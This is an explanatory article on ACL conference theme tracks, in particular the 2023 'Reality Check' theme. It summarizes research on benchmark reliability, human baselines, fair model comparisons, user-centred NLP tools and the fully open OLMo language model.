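# Theme Tracks at ACL Conferences, Including "Reality Check"

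## What is a theme track, and which themes have ACL conferences chosen?

A theme track is a conference submission category for papers on a topic that the organizers choose for that year. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the building and study of computer systems that handle human language. Its conferences offer the theme track alongside about two dozen standing categories, such as machine translation and question answering. The society shares its name with its annual meeting, so "ACL 2023" means the meeting in Toronto in July 2023. Its North American chapter, NAACL, also runs a conference under its own name, and a third large ACL conference, EMNLP, focuses on empirical methods in NLP.

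In NLP, as in much of computer science, a paper in a conference's proceedings is a full publication, and researchers compete to publish there much as scientists in other fields compete to publish in journals. ACL's annual meeting had its first theme in 2020. Its program chairs, the researchers who run the selection of papers, have picked a new one every year since.

### From submission to publication

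Authors anonymously submit a long paper of up to eight pages or a short one of up to four. Usually three anonymous reviewers assess it, and the authors may reply. An area chair checks that each paper in a batch has suitable reviewers, then summarizes the reviews and discussion in a "meta-review" with a recommendation. Senior area chairs compare the papers across a whole subject area. ACL's *Call for Papers* for 2022 asked them for a short written justification of every decision. The program chairs make the final decisions. The chairs' message in ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2023) reports 4,864 papers that year, with 4,024 reviewers, 445 secondary reviewers, 438 area chairs and 70 senior area chairs.

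Accepted papers appear either in the main conference, which is more selective, or in Findings, an online companion publication. Findings is for papers that the program committee considers solid work with enough substance but does not select for the main conference. The ACL 2023 chairs tried to make the line between the two explicit by asking reviewers to score soundness and excitement separately. They wanted every sound paper to appear in some ACL venue, and the main conference's limited space to go to the papers that excited people most.

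Since 2021, much of the reviewing has moved to a shared service, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which separates reviewing a paper from deciding whether to publish it. According to ACL Rolling Review's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences*, authors submit a paper to ARR and receive reviews and a meta-review. They can then revise the paper for another cycle or "commit" it, which means sending it with its reviews to a conference, where senior area chairs and program chairs accept or reject it. ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2026 lists a submission deadline of January 5, reviews on March 10, a commitment deadline of March 14, and a decision on April 4.

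### What the theme track adds

The chairs of ACL 2020 explained their new track in ACL's *PC Blog Post on Theme*. They argued that the field was growing so fast that researchers ought to stop and consider where they had been and where they should be going. A regular paper may discuss the limits of the best current systems, but it usually offers a detailed solution to one specific problem and evaluates it. A theme paper looks across a class of related problems or approaches and need not present a new solution or result. The track therefore allowed position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new system or experiment. The chairs also wanted in-depth studies of existing systems and "blue sky" proposals for new directions.

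The chairs also adapted the reviewing to the theme. One senior area chair ran the track with several area chairs, and reviewers had a separate form and instructions. The chairs planned to accept papers based on how much each helped the community understand where it stood and where it was going. Authors selected the theme when they submitted, and could name a related subject area so that its specialists could help with the reviewing. According to ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), the chairs introduced the theme track that year along with three others, on ethics, the interpretation and analysis of models, and formal theory. Ethics and interpretability have remained subject areas every year since, while the theme changes annually.

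The ACL 2020 call also offered a special session and a Thematic Paper Award, in addition to the usual best paper awards. Most later chairs have repeated the offer. The ACL 2023 program had a poster session for the theme, and ACL's *Conference Overview* for 2025 lists a session of theme papers followed by an hour-long panel on the same subject.

Some themes examine the field itself, and others address a neglected subject. In 2021, when the annual meeting merged with the International Joint Conference on Natural Language Processing (IJCNLP), the chairs wrote in ACL's *Final CFP* that the main conference had never highlighted work for social benefit. They also asked for papers on harms. The 2022 chairs based their theme on the fact that most speech and language technology serves a small subset of the world's more than 7,000 living languages. ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2024 focused on reproducibility.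 ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* announced the 2025 theme, generalization, which is how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. The 2026 theme, explainability, covers ways to make a model's decisions understandable to people and to test whether an explanation accurately reflects what the model did.

"Reality Check", the theme of 2023, appeared in ACL's *Main Conference* (2022) call. The full list, from each year's call, runs as follows.

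| Annual meeting | Theme | Route for theme papers | Session and award in the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 | Taking Stock of Where We've Been and Where We're Going | Direct to the conference | Yes |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | NLP for Social Good | Direct to the conference | No mention |
| ACL 2022 | Language Diversity: from Low-Resource to Endangered Languages | ARR | Yes |
| ACL 2023 | Reality Check | Direct or ARR | Yes |
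| ACL 2024 | Open science, open data, and open models for reproducible NLP research | ARR | No mention |
| ACL 2025 | Generalization of NLP Models | ARR | Yes |
| ACL 2026 | Explainability of NLP Models | ARR | Yes |

Theme tracks have spread to NAACL and EMNLP. NAACL had a human-centered theme in 2022. Its 2025 theme was "NLP in a Multicultural World", according to its *Second Call for Main Conference Papers*. The theme in EMNLP's 2025 *Call for Main Conference Papers* is "Interdisciplinary Recontextualization of NLP".

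The subject of a theme can later become an ordinary area. Human-centered NLP was one by ACL 2025, and the areas for 2026 include NLP for social good and generalizability. It is hard to tell from the lists whether the themes caused this, since chairs also create areas when submissions on a subject grow.

### "Reality Check"

The program chairs of ACL 2023, Jordan Boyd-Graber, Naoaki Okazaki and Anna Rogers, built their theme around benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The ACL 2020 chairs had already noted that the best systems approached human performance on several benchmarks. The 2023 chairs wanted to know in what ways such gains were meaningful.

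They acknowledged that current systems perform much better than their rule-based predecessors and fail more gracefully, but saw growing evidence that the new systems were brittle in other ways. A model may do badly on text from a domain it wasn't trained on, or on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool it. It may rely on spurious linguistic or social patterns that happen to occur with the right answer in its training data. Some models overlook negation, treating "not good" as praise, but change their answers when a user only rewords or reorders a prompt.

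The chairs then asked five questions. Two of them concern leaderboards: whether higher scores translate into better performance in real use, and whether the scores reliably compare competing models. The answers can differ, since a benchmark of exam questions might correctly rank models by their skill at exam questions and still be a poor guide to which one a hospital should buy. The chairs also asked which tasks, if any, researchers can claim to have "solved", and whether scientific understanding (of language, of cognition, of deep learning itself) has grown as much as performance has.

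Finally, the chairs asked what NLP venues could do about selective reporting in engineering papers. Researchers have an incentive to publish only their most successful results, especially when the system is a commercial product. The chairs set the rules for one such venue themselves, and that year they required every paper to have a section on its limitations. Submissions to the theme could be empirical or theoretical, surveys or position papers, long or short.

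The ACL 2023 theme was probably not a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. The second call for papers, with the full text of the theme, came out three weeks later, on December 20, but the news list of ACL (2023) records a first call on October 7, almost eight weeks before the release. An undated and evidently earlier version, ACL's *Call for Papers* for 2023, already has the theme in practically the same words, including the five questions. It lacks the December call's separate area for large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The chairs later explained that they had followed the example of EMNLP 2022 and the growth of submissions on the subject, so that addition may not have been a reaction to ChatGPT either.

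So the theme was almost certainly chosen before ChatGPT's release, but the papers could have been written after it. Submissions through ARR were due on December 15, 2022, and direct submissions were due on January 20, 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT became public.

### The human-centered and open science calls

The NAACL 2022 chairs asked on the theme page for research involving the people a system affects, whether they use it, develop it or provide its data. They particularly wanted work that combined NLP with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. Suitable methods included interviews and other qualitative research, as well as participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it.

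The chairs gave examples to show that a worthy purpose alone did not qualify a paper for the theme. Suppose a team improves semantic parsing, the conversion of sentences into a formal representation of their meaning, to help people find information. The paper belongs in the regular track if the team tests its technique on a standard benchmark, but it fits the theme if the team studies how much users come to trust the system's predictions. A translation benchmark for under-studied languages would qualify if the researchers took a participatory approach to collecting the data and designing the evaluation. A technique for explaining a model's output would qualify if its developers studied how the explanations affected the people who read them. The chairs also listed existing papers that fit the theme, including ones on a spellchecker for people with dyslexia and a participatory project on machine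 translation for African languages.

The ACL 2024 call on open science reads more like an argument than the other two. The chairs wrote that LLMs had become a general-purpose tool for NLP, but that companies often offered them only as closed services, accessed through an interface, with no public information about their size or training data. Researchers who want to reproduce an earlier result therefore depend on a model that its owner can change or withdraw. Comparing a new method with a closed model may also be unfair, because the closed model's training data could contain the test items, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. The chairs saw a serious risk to progress in the field.

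Their remedy was to promote open models and open-source software as an alternative. They invited high-quality datasets, well-documented models, software toolboxes and new ideas for evaluation, as well as surveys and position papers. They asked about the benefits and risks of releasing data and models, the risks of keeping them closed, what would motivate researchers to build and adopt open resources, and what documentation, licensing and testing a release needs to be scientifically useful. Unlike the "Reality Check" chairs, who had left open how much the field's progress was worth, the 2024 chairs had largely decided that openness was good, though they did ask about its risks, "if any".

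### Who reviewed the theme papers

The three conferences also handled their theme papers differently. In NAACL 2022's *Call for Main Conference Papers*, the chairs directed theme papers to the conference's own site, with a separate pool of reviewers and a separate form, and sent everything else through ARR. They explained in NAACL's *Main Conference Review Process* that they did this because the theme papers were interdisciplinary and needed reviewers who knew human-computer interaction as well as NLP. Some of the people they recruited did not usually publish at NLP conferences. ACL 2022 kept its theme papers inside ARR, but its chairs arranged to help select the editors and reviewers for them and to supply a special review form.

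Authors could submit any paper to ACL 2023, on the theme or not, either directly or through ARR. There were 4,559 direct submissions and 305 through ARR. Direct submissions received three new reviews, to which authors could respond. ARR papers arrived with their reviews already written and went to the senior area chairs. Their authors could add a response but could not revise the text, except to supply a missing limitations section. The chairs matched papers to reviewers by type of contribution as well as by subject, which in principle gave a position paper a better chance of reaching a reviewer willing to consider it.

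By 2024 this choice no longer existed, because the program chairs of that year's ACL, NAACL and EACL (the European chapter's conference) had agreed to take submissions only through ARR. ACL has done the same since. None of its calls from 2024 to 2026 mentions a separate form or reviewer pool for the theme, so theme papers, such as position papers on open science, went to the same reviewing service as other submissions.

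## What did the "Reality Check" papers find?

The theme's oral session in Toronto on the afternoon of July 10, 2023, had six papers, and ACL's conference program lists nine more in a virtual poster session that morning. Several of the researchers re-examined a comparison that had favored a new method or model to see whether it was fair. Many of the scores they reported are now only of historical interest, but the faults they found in the comparisons mostly still matter because they can occur with any model.

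### Cheap labels and the clean examples behind them

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) won the award for best theme paper, according to Saarland University, where three of the five authors worked. It examines weakly supervised learning. An NLP system usually learns a task from examples that people have labeled, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, but this labeling is expensive. Weakly supervised learning instead uses labels from a cheap source, such as a rule that marks any review containing "wonderful" as positive. Many of these labels are wrong, and a neural network can learn the errors along with the task. By 2023 researchers had published a series of methods for resisting those errors, and on some datasets the reported results matched those of systems trained on carefully labeled data.

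Those results relied on correctly labeled data outside the training set. Developers normally hold back some examples as a "validation set", which they use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. In research on weak supervision, the validation examples had correct labels and often numbered in the thousands. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that anyone who had those examples could train on them directly.

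They tested this on eight English datasets. All the methods started from the pretrained language model RoBERTa. The simplest was plain fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on the weak labels. The most sophisticated included COSINE, which at the time had the best results on the field's standard benchmark.

The researchers first removed the clean validation examples and chose the settings either at random or with weakly labeled examples. The trained models then did barely better than the labeling rules themselves, so there was little point in training them. When the researchers restored a few clean examples per class (a class is one of the possible answers, such as "positive"), most of the methods began to work. The gains usually leveled off at around 30 examples per class.

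They then used the same few clean examples for training instead of validation. With around five per class, COSINE still performed better. With ten per class, a lightweight form of fine-tuning called LoRA beat it on three of the four text classification datasets. On the film review dataset, ten per class meant 20 reviews, while COSINE had the same 20 for validation and another 20,000 with weak labels. To identify how two things in a sentence are related, fine-tuning often needed 10 to 20 examples per class to overtake COSINE. To find names in text, it needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

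Zhu and colleagues also tested whether combining both kinds of label would help, by training models on the weak labels and then continuing on the clean ones. With this extra step, plain fine-tuning roughly matched the sophisticated methods, even with five clean examples per class, and used much less computing. With 50 per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The most useful clean examples were those that contradicted the weak labels, since they could correct errors the model had learned.

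The exact crossover at ten examples is specific to RoBERTa and to weak labels that mostly came from simple rules. Zhu and colleagues didn't test labels written by a large language model, and they warned that weak supervision might do better in languages without a strong pretrained model. Their rule for counting labeled data still applies in these cases. The count includes all the labeled data that went into a method, including the data used to choose settings. Likewise, if a researcher picks a prompt by trying it on hundreds of labeled questions, the result doesn't show what a model can do with only four.

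### What "superhuman" scores measured

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), examined how benchmark creators had measured the human performance that models had supposedly surpassed. They focused on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The human baseline had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. On six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, at least one of the top five systems outscored people.

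Researchers measured the human scores in quite different ways. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the creators drew about 100 test questions, had five paid workers answer each one, and took the majority answer. For a task on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, researchers instead averaged the scores of individual annotators. On the first version of SQuAD, researchers compared one worker's answer with other workers' answers, so a reasonable answer could lose points for being different. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks nobody reported it. Low pay may have led workers to answer less carefully.

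People and models were also scored on different sets of questions. BoolQ, the yes-or-no question task in SuperGLUE, has 3,245 test questions, but people answered only 100 of them. They scored 89.0, against 92.4 for the best of the five leading systems. With a sample of 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the model's lead.

Some of the official answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. In another task, the key accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass" for the same question. Twenty-five people at a conference in Copenhagen also answered six of the word-meaning items, and on three of them most people disagreed with the key. Seventeen thought that "fall" had different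 meanings in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", which the key treats as the same. Six items are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how debatable such items can be.

An invented example shows how errors in an answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on ten. A careful reader answers 95 correctly, including those ten, but gets no credit for the ten and scores 85. A model trained on data with the same kinds of error answers 82 of the other 90 questions correctly. On the ten with a wrong key, it gives the key's answer to six and the correct answer to four, so it scores 88 with only 86 correct answers. The model therefore scores three points higher than the reader, although she answered nine more questions correctly.

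There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Tedeschi and colleagues cite Nangia and Bowman's 2019 study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which all five annotators agreed, people's scores rose relative to the systems' by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the systems did worse on these clearer questions than on the full test, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the data.

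The model results in the paper are out of date. ChatGPT scored 58 on a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects where the human baseline was 100, and the paper set it aside as too weak to matter for its question. Models have improved greatly since then, and a claim that they outperform people no longer has to rest on SuperGLUE. The paper argued only that these comparisons couldn't show whether models or people were better, not that people were. Its advice on human baselines is as useful as it was. It recommends reporting who the people were, how they were trained and paid, and which items they answered, and publishing their individual answers.

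### ChatGPT on benchmarks and in use

Two theme papers tested ChatGPT directly, in nearly opposite ways. *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, a Findings paper by Laskar, Bari and colleagues, is the broad one, covering 140 tasks and about 255,000 responses. ChatGPT could attempt a wide variety of tasks and did well on several benchmarks, but it was still far from reliably solving many of the harder tasks.

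That verdict applied to a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The risk that a closed model has already seen the test items has lasted longer, and asking more questions doesn't remove it. The ACL 2024 chairs also raised this risk, and *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) called it a key challenge in evaluating ChatGPT.

For *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dance, to each write five common and five specialized questions about their own subject. ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for web search, answered all 100 questions, and the experts rated the answers from 1 to 5.

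The experts found the answers coherent (4.5 on average) and concise (4.2). Accuracy varied more, with 111 of the 200 answers receiving one of the top two ratings and 38 one of the bottom two. Answers to specialized questions were only slightly worse than answers to common ones. Since good and bad answers were almost equally fluent, a non-expert would have had trouble telling them apart. When asked whether the opera singer Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT said no and then gave her birthplace as New York.

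Most answers had no source. Only 11 of ChatGPT's answers and 19 of YouChat's scored above the minimum for sourcing. In one case, YouChat named a journal article that neither the authors nor the neuroscientist who had asked the question could find. She still rated the answer completely accurate. Three of the ten experts would recommend ChatGPT for professional use, and none would recommend YouChat. But for general questions, 70% would recommend the chatbots, compared with 60% for Wikipedia.

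This was a small study. The authors recruited the experts from their own networks, surveyed six in January and four in May, and let each expert apply their own standard of accuracy. The finding about missing sources is the most dated, because chat assistants can now search the web and cite what they find. Researchers now check those citations. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures the share of an answer's checkable claims that credible sources support, and the share that rests on low-credibility sources. The second measure matters because an assistant can accurately repeat what an unreliable site says.

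In *Mind the Gap between the Application Track and the Real World*, Ganesh, Cao and colleagues (2023) surveyed papers from the NLP applications tracks of ACL 2020 and EMNLP 2020 and compared each paper's real-world motivation with its experiment. Many of the experiments used simplified inputs or evaluations. The researchers then tested a system for understanding educational dialogue under realistic classroom conditions, and its performance deteriorated. The result shows that simplified tests can miss such problems, though one classroom system can't show how large the problem is elsewhere.

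Speech is a common source of such trouble. Another paper in the session, *Why Aren't We NER Yet?*, examined how speech recognition errors affect name detection in transcripts of spontaneous speech.

A later experiment had a similar result with chatbots. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, in conversation with one of two language models. They compared the results of 7,336 conversations with those of the models alone and the people alone. A model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, and the differences were significant in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence on the chairs' question of whether leaderboard gains carry over to real use, though better models may change the size of the difference.

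### Which change made BERT better?

When a new model beats an old one, the two usually differ in several ways. Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, compared this to a trial in which patients take drug A ten times a day and drug B twice. If A works better, the cause could be the drug or the dose. They called the accumulated uncertainty "scientific debt", after the technical debt that programmers build up by writing software in a hurry.

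Their example was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It easily beat two earlier models, ELMo and GPT-1. BERT's main novelty was its training exercise, in which developers hid about 15% of the words in a text and the model learned to predict them from the words on both sides. GPT-1 predicted each word only from the words before it, while ELMo combined a model that read left to right with one that read right to left. But BERT also had more training data than either. Unlike ELMo, it used the Transformer, a newer network design, and the whole model was adjusted for each task.

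Nityasya and colleagues retrained all three on the same data, with the same Transformer design and similar tuning effort. They changed ELMo slightly by averaging the predictions of its two halves. They also combined a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one after fine-tuning each separately. The scores below are averages on GLUE.

| Model | As first published | Under equal conditions | Equal conditions, one-fifth of the training |
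|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | Not reported |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left pair | None | 76.3 | 75.9 |

BERT's lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2, so most of the original gap came from the data, the Transformer and the fuller fine-tuning, not from the new exercise. ELMo received all three together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The new exercise did help, since BERT stayed 2.6 points ahead of GPT-1. With one-fifth of the training, however, that lead fell to half a point, and the simple pair of models beat BERT. The paper's explanation is that BERT learns only from the hidden words, while a left-to-right model learns from every word. Someone with little computing power might therefore have been better off with the older approach.

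No one has to choose among these three models today, and most large language models now learn by predicting the next word, as GPT-1 did. The paper also acknowledges that its results might change with other settings, larger models or other languages. But this kind of check has become harder to run. Even with small models, the study took as much computing as training ten BERTs, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model at all.

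Controlled comparisons can also lead to better systems. As an example, the paper cites a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who systematically varied model size and the amount of training data. They found that developers had been making models too large for the data they used. They then trained a smaller model on more data, and it outperformed much larger ones.

### When is a lead on the leaderboard just luck?

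Even a fair comparison of two systems can give the wrong winner by chance. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a Findings paper, proposed a way to estimate how likely that is for tasks on which people disagree, such as rating how toxic a comment is. A different set of comments might have favored the other system, and different raters, or another run of the same system, might have given different answers.

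The method starts with several human ratings and several outputs from each system for every item. The researcher measures how close each system comes to the human ratings and notes the gap between the two systems. To simulate two equally good systems, the researcher then pools both systems' outputs for each item and draws two artificial systems from the pool, so any gap between these is due to chance. This is repeated many times. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, and by convention a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

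Wein and colleagues compared versions of the procedure in a simulator where they could calculate the true p-value. They simulated 1,000 items with five responses each, and tried eight ways of scoring and six ways of resampling. When the two systems differed only slightly, an approach that used one fixed response per item missed the true p-value by at least 0.06, which is more than the threshold for significance. Resampling the items and keeping all five responses reduced the error to 0.002 with the best scoring method. Keeping all the responses also worked well with human ratings from a real collection of toxic comments, although the competing systems were still simulated. The best scoring method was different there, so a team can't use the same one for every task.

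Later work on large language models addresses the same problem. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024), nearly all statistical checks in AI evaluation account for variation among test items but ignore variation in the responses of people and models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise caused by changes in a model's answers and noise caused by differences in question difficulty. Asking each question repeatedly can reduce only the first kind. Comparing two models question by question often reduces the second, because similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

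Comparing two models question by question can be much more precise than comparing their total scores. Suppose model A answers 820 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 800. If we know only the totals, the two-point lead has a standard error of about 1.8 points and could easily be luck. But if we also know that both models got 790 questions right and 170 wrong, that only A got another 30 right, and that only B got the last ten, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. The same lead is then strong evidence that A is better on questions of this kind. A leaderboard that publishes only total scores doesn't give readers enough information to tell whether a lead like this is strong evidence or could easily be luck.

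## What did the human-centered and open science themes draw?

The human-centered theme at NAACL 2022 drew 52 submissions, and the chairs accepted 14, all of them long papers. This 27% acceptance rate isn't comparable with the conference's overall rate of 41%, which leaves out papers that authors held back after seeing their ARR reviews, whereas the theme's rate counts every submission. A better comparison is the previous year's conference, which accepted 26% before the move to ARR, so theme papers seem to have had about the usual chance of acceptance.

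### A note-writing tool for doctors

In *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software*, Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) described how they developed a tool at Babylon, a digital healthcare company, to draft a doctor's notes during a video consultation. Earlier research had mostly scored generated notes for qualities such as accuracy and fluency, and had rarely examined how clinicians would use them. NAACL's *Best papers* page lists the paper as the best on the theme.

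The researchers began by interviewing seven clinicians. Appointments typically lasted ten minutes, and six of the seven said this forced them to type while the patient was talking. The clinicians also named tasks that would be hard for software, such as recording what they saw on the video but didn't say aloud. Six found it difficult to write about a patient they suspected of lying, because Babylon's patients can read their notes.

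Five other doctors then watched mock-ups of three designs. The first showed a live transcript, then a note at the end of the call. The second showed only the final note, and the third built up the note during the call. All five doctors found the transcript distracting and disliked it. They strongly preferred the note that built up, because they could check it as they went along. The researchers had expected the tool's main benefit to be saving time, but the doctors thought it would help more by letting them concentrate on the patient.

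The next step was a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a person stands in for software that doesn't exist yet. Five more doctors held mock consultations with an actor while a colleague typed the "generated" notes into a shared slide presentation. In their first consultation, the doctors kept glancing at the notes and the conversation suffered. Later they relied on the notes more and typed less.

The team's existing model could write a note only from a complete transcript, so they retrained it to add sentences as the conversation went on, without changing earlier ones that a doctor might already have checked. They also removed diagnoses and treatment advice from its training data to reduce the risk that a mistake would influence a medical decision.

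Five doctors used the new version with real patients for three weeks, in just over 300 consultations. One copied 97% of the generated text into their notes and another only 13%. The doctors always edited the text before using it, and in difficult consultations, such as some about mental health, they went back to writing their own notes. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of how easy it was to focus on the patient rose from 6.2 to 8.3, but their rating of how easy it was to finish the notes within the ten minutes rose only from 4.8 to 5.5. These results roughly match what the doctors who saw the mock-ups had predicted.

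The evidence is thin, as the paper partly acknowledges. Five of the company's doctors rated their own experience, with no comparison group. The team had also told them to keep recording the key information by hand, so the test couldn't show how much time the tool might save. It also didn't measure whether the finished notes contained fewer errors. A current language model would write much better drafts, but the doctors' wish to check a note while the patient is still there has little to do with model quality.

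### Correcting human translators

*Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (Lin, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) received an honorable mention for contribution to the theme. Researchers had long worked on correcting machine translations automatically. Lin and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley and the translation company Lilt, wanted to do the same for human translations. They collected 35,261 sentences that professionals had translated from English to German for three clients, along with a more senior translator's corrections.

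People and machines made different mistakes. Awkward phrasing appeared in 74% of the sentences in a sample of faulty machine translations, but never in more than 22% of those in the human translations. The most common human errors were grammar mistakes in a sportswear company's marketing, mismatches with the English in industrial product names, and departures from the client's preferences in software tutorials.

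The researchers therefore made training examples by randomly inserting, deleting, swapping or repeating letters and words in correct German sentences. The model learned to restore the original, using the English sentence as a guide. It did better on all three clients' texts than an otherwise identical model trained on machine translation errors.

Its scores were still unimpressive. On the sportswear text, 57% of its corrections matched the senior translator's (its precision), but it made only 9% of the corrections that the senior translator had made (its recall). The researchers combined the two in a measure called F0.5, which gives precision more weight because a bad suggestion can spoil a good translation:

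F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

This gives a score of 28 out of 100, which hardly suggests a useful product.

To find out whether it was useful anyway, nine professional translators each reviewed 74 of the sportswear sentences, with the model's suggestions switched on for a random half. They accepted 79% of the suggestions they saw. A tenth translator then ranked the nine versions of each sentence. Where the model had made a suggestion, the median rank was first if the reviewer had seen it and second if not, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers also typed less with the suggestions on.

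The reviewers didn't work faster with suggestions, however. The median review time was 367 milliseconds per character with suggestions and 361 without. Reviewers took 328 milliseconds per character on sentences where they accepted the suggestion and 841 where they rejected it, so bad suggestions may have cancelled out the time that good ones saved. Harder sentences could also explain part of that difference. Five of the nine reviewers said they needed to be able to rely on the tool. One pointed out that they had to read the whole sentence anyway to look for errors the tool had missed.

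The quality result also needs some care. The translator who ranked the versions had approved the reference translations, so the ranking partly measured how well each version followed this client's conventions, which the model had learned from the same source. Reviewers also accepted 79% of suggestions, although only 57% of the model's corrections on the full test set matched the reference. Some of the corrections that didn't match were probably legitimate alternatives, but the reviewers were new to this client and may have been too trusting.

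### Other work with users

NAACL 2022 had no regular area for human-centered research, so the papers in its "Human-Centered NLP" session were very probably theme papers too. For one, Lai and colleagues had 72 people either write summaries or edit machine-written ones. Editing helped people who didn't know the subject, but not when the draft contained inaccuracies. For another, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 61 about how they evaluate systems that generate text, to identify assumptions they often leave unstated.

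*User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) addresses a problem in translating from English to Arabic. A sentence such as "I am tired" takes a different form in Arabic depending on whether a man or a woman says it, so a translation system has to guess. The paper presents a system that rewrites a sentence to suit the gender of both the speaker and the person addressed, and shows that it can correct the output of a commercial translator. The purpose is human-centered, but the main result is a score of 88.4 on a test set. The chairs' examples assigned papers that only tested a technique on a benchmark to the regular track, so the chairs seem to have applied the distinction loosely.

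### What OLMo released

The open science theme at ACL 2024 drew *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. According to *A way with words and trillions of tokens* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School, the OLMo paper won the award for best theme paper, and the paper on its training data, Dolma, won one for best resource paper.

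For some time, companies had been releasing models they called open, but they usually released only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and train it further, but can't find out what data it learned from. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Many releases fall somewhere in between, as Groeneveld and colleagues describe.

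| Model | What its developers released besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | A brief report |
| LLaMA | Detailed instructions for adapting the model |
| MPT | Many details, including the mix of training data, but not the data |
| Falcon | Part of the training data |
| Pythia, BLOOM | Training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints |
| OLMo | All of these, plus training logs and evaluation tools |

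The first OLMo release had four versions with about 7 billion weights and one with about 1 billion. Each was trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Ai2 also published hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Dolma contains about 2.7 trillion tokens from 4.4 billion documents. Web pages supply 82% of the tokens, and the rest come from computer code, Reddit, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. Researchers can reconstruct which texts were used at each training step.

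Groeneveld and colleagues trained OLMo on two computer clusters, one with AMD chips and one with NVIDIA chips, and got nearly identical results. On eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 69.3, compared with 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size and 63.0 for the similarly sized Pythia. OLMo had nearly caught up with the open-weight models of its size, which no earlier release as open as Pythia had done in this comparison.

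### What researchers can do with the training data

For example, this access lets researchers test how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. The usual measure is perplexity, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. If the test passages were in the training data, the perplexity may be too low.

Ai2's researchers tested the model on Paloma, a collection of passages from 585 sources that range from *The New York Times* to a Reddit forum on depression. Before training the model, they searched the training data for paragraphs from Paloma and removed every document that contained one. Reworded copies could still have remained, but outsiders can search the data for those too. If a model is closed, or only its weights are open, outsiders can't search its training data, let alone train a second model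 without the documents that contain test passages.

A newer problem has made such checks more valuable. Developers now often improve a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correctly answering problems with known answers. Researchers found that meaningless rewards could sometimes work as well as real ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) connects such results with test questions in the model's earlier training data. The model may already know the answers, in which case almost any further training would bring them out. Outsiders couldn't check for this in the leading experiments, which had used open-weight models whose training data was secret. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published a set of practice problems after removing those that overlapped with the model's earlier training data. Researchers who use this set can be much more confident that an improvement comes from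 the rewards.

### The argument about openness

The ACL 2024 call raised several risks, and Groeneveld and colleagues are mainly concerned with those of keeping models closed. They argue that researchers need full access to study a model's biases and dangers as well as its strengths, and that a large and varied set of open models offers the best hope of understanding language models. The perplexity experiment supports at least part of this, since querying a finished model cannot establish what data it was trained on.

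The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. The owner of a closed model can correct a fault, block an abusive user or shut the service down. The developer can't do any of this once people have their own copies of the weights, and users can retrain a copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Ettinger and colleagues present the ability to intervene at any stage of a model's development as an advantage of Olmo 3. This helps researchers, but the same ability is equally available to someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

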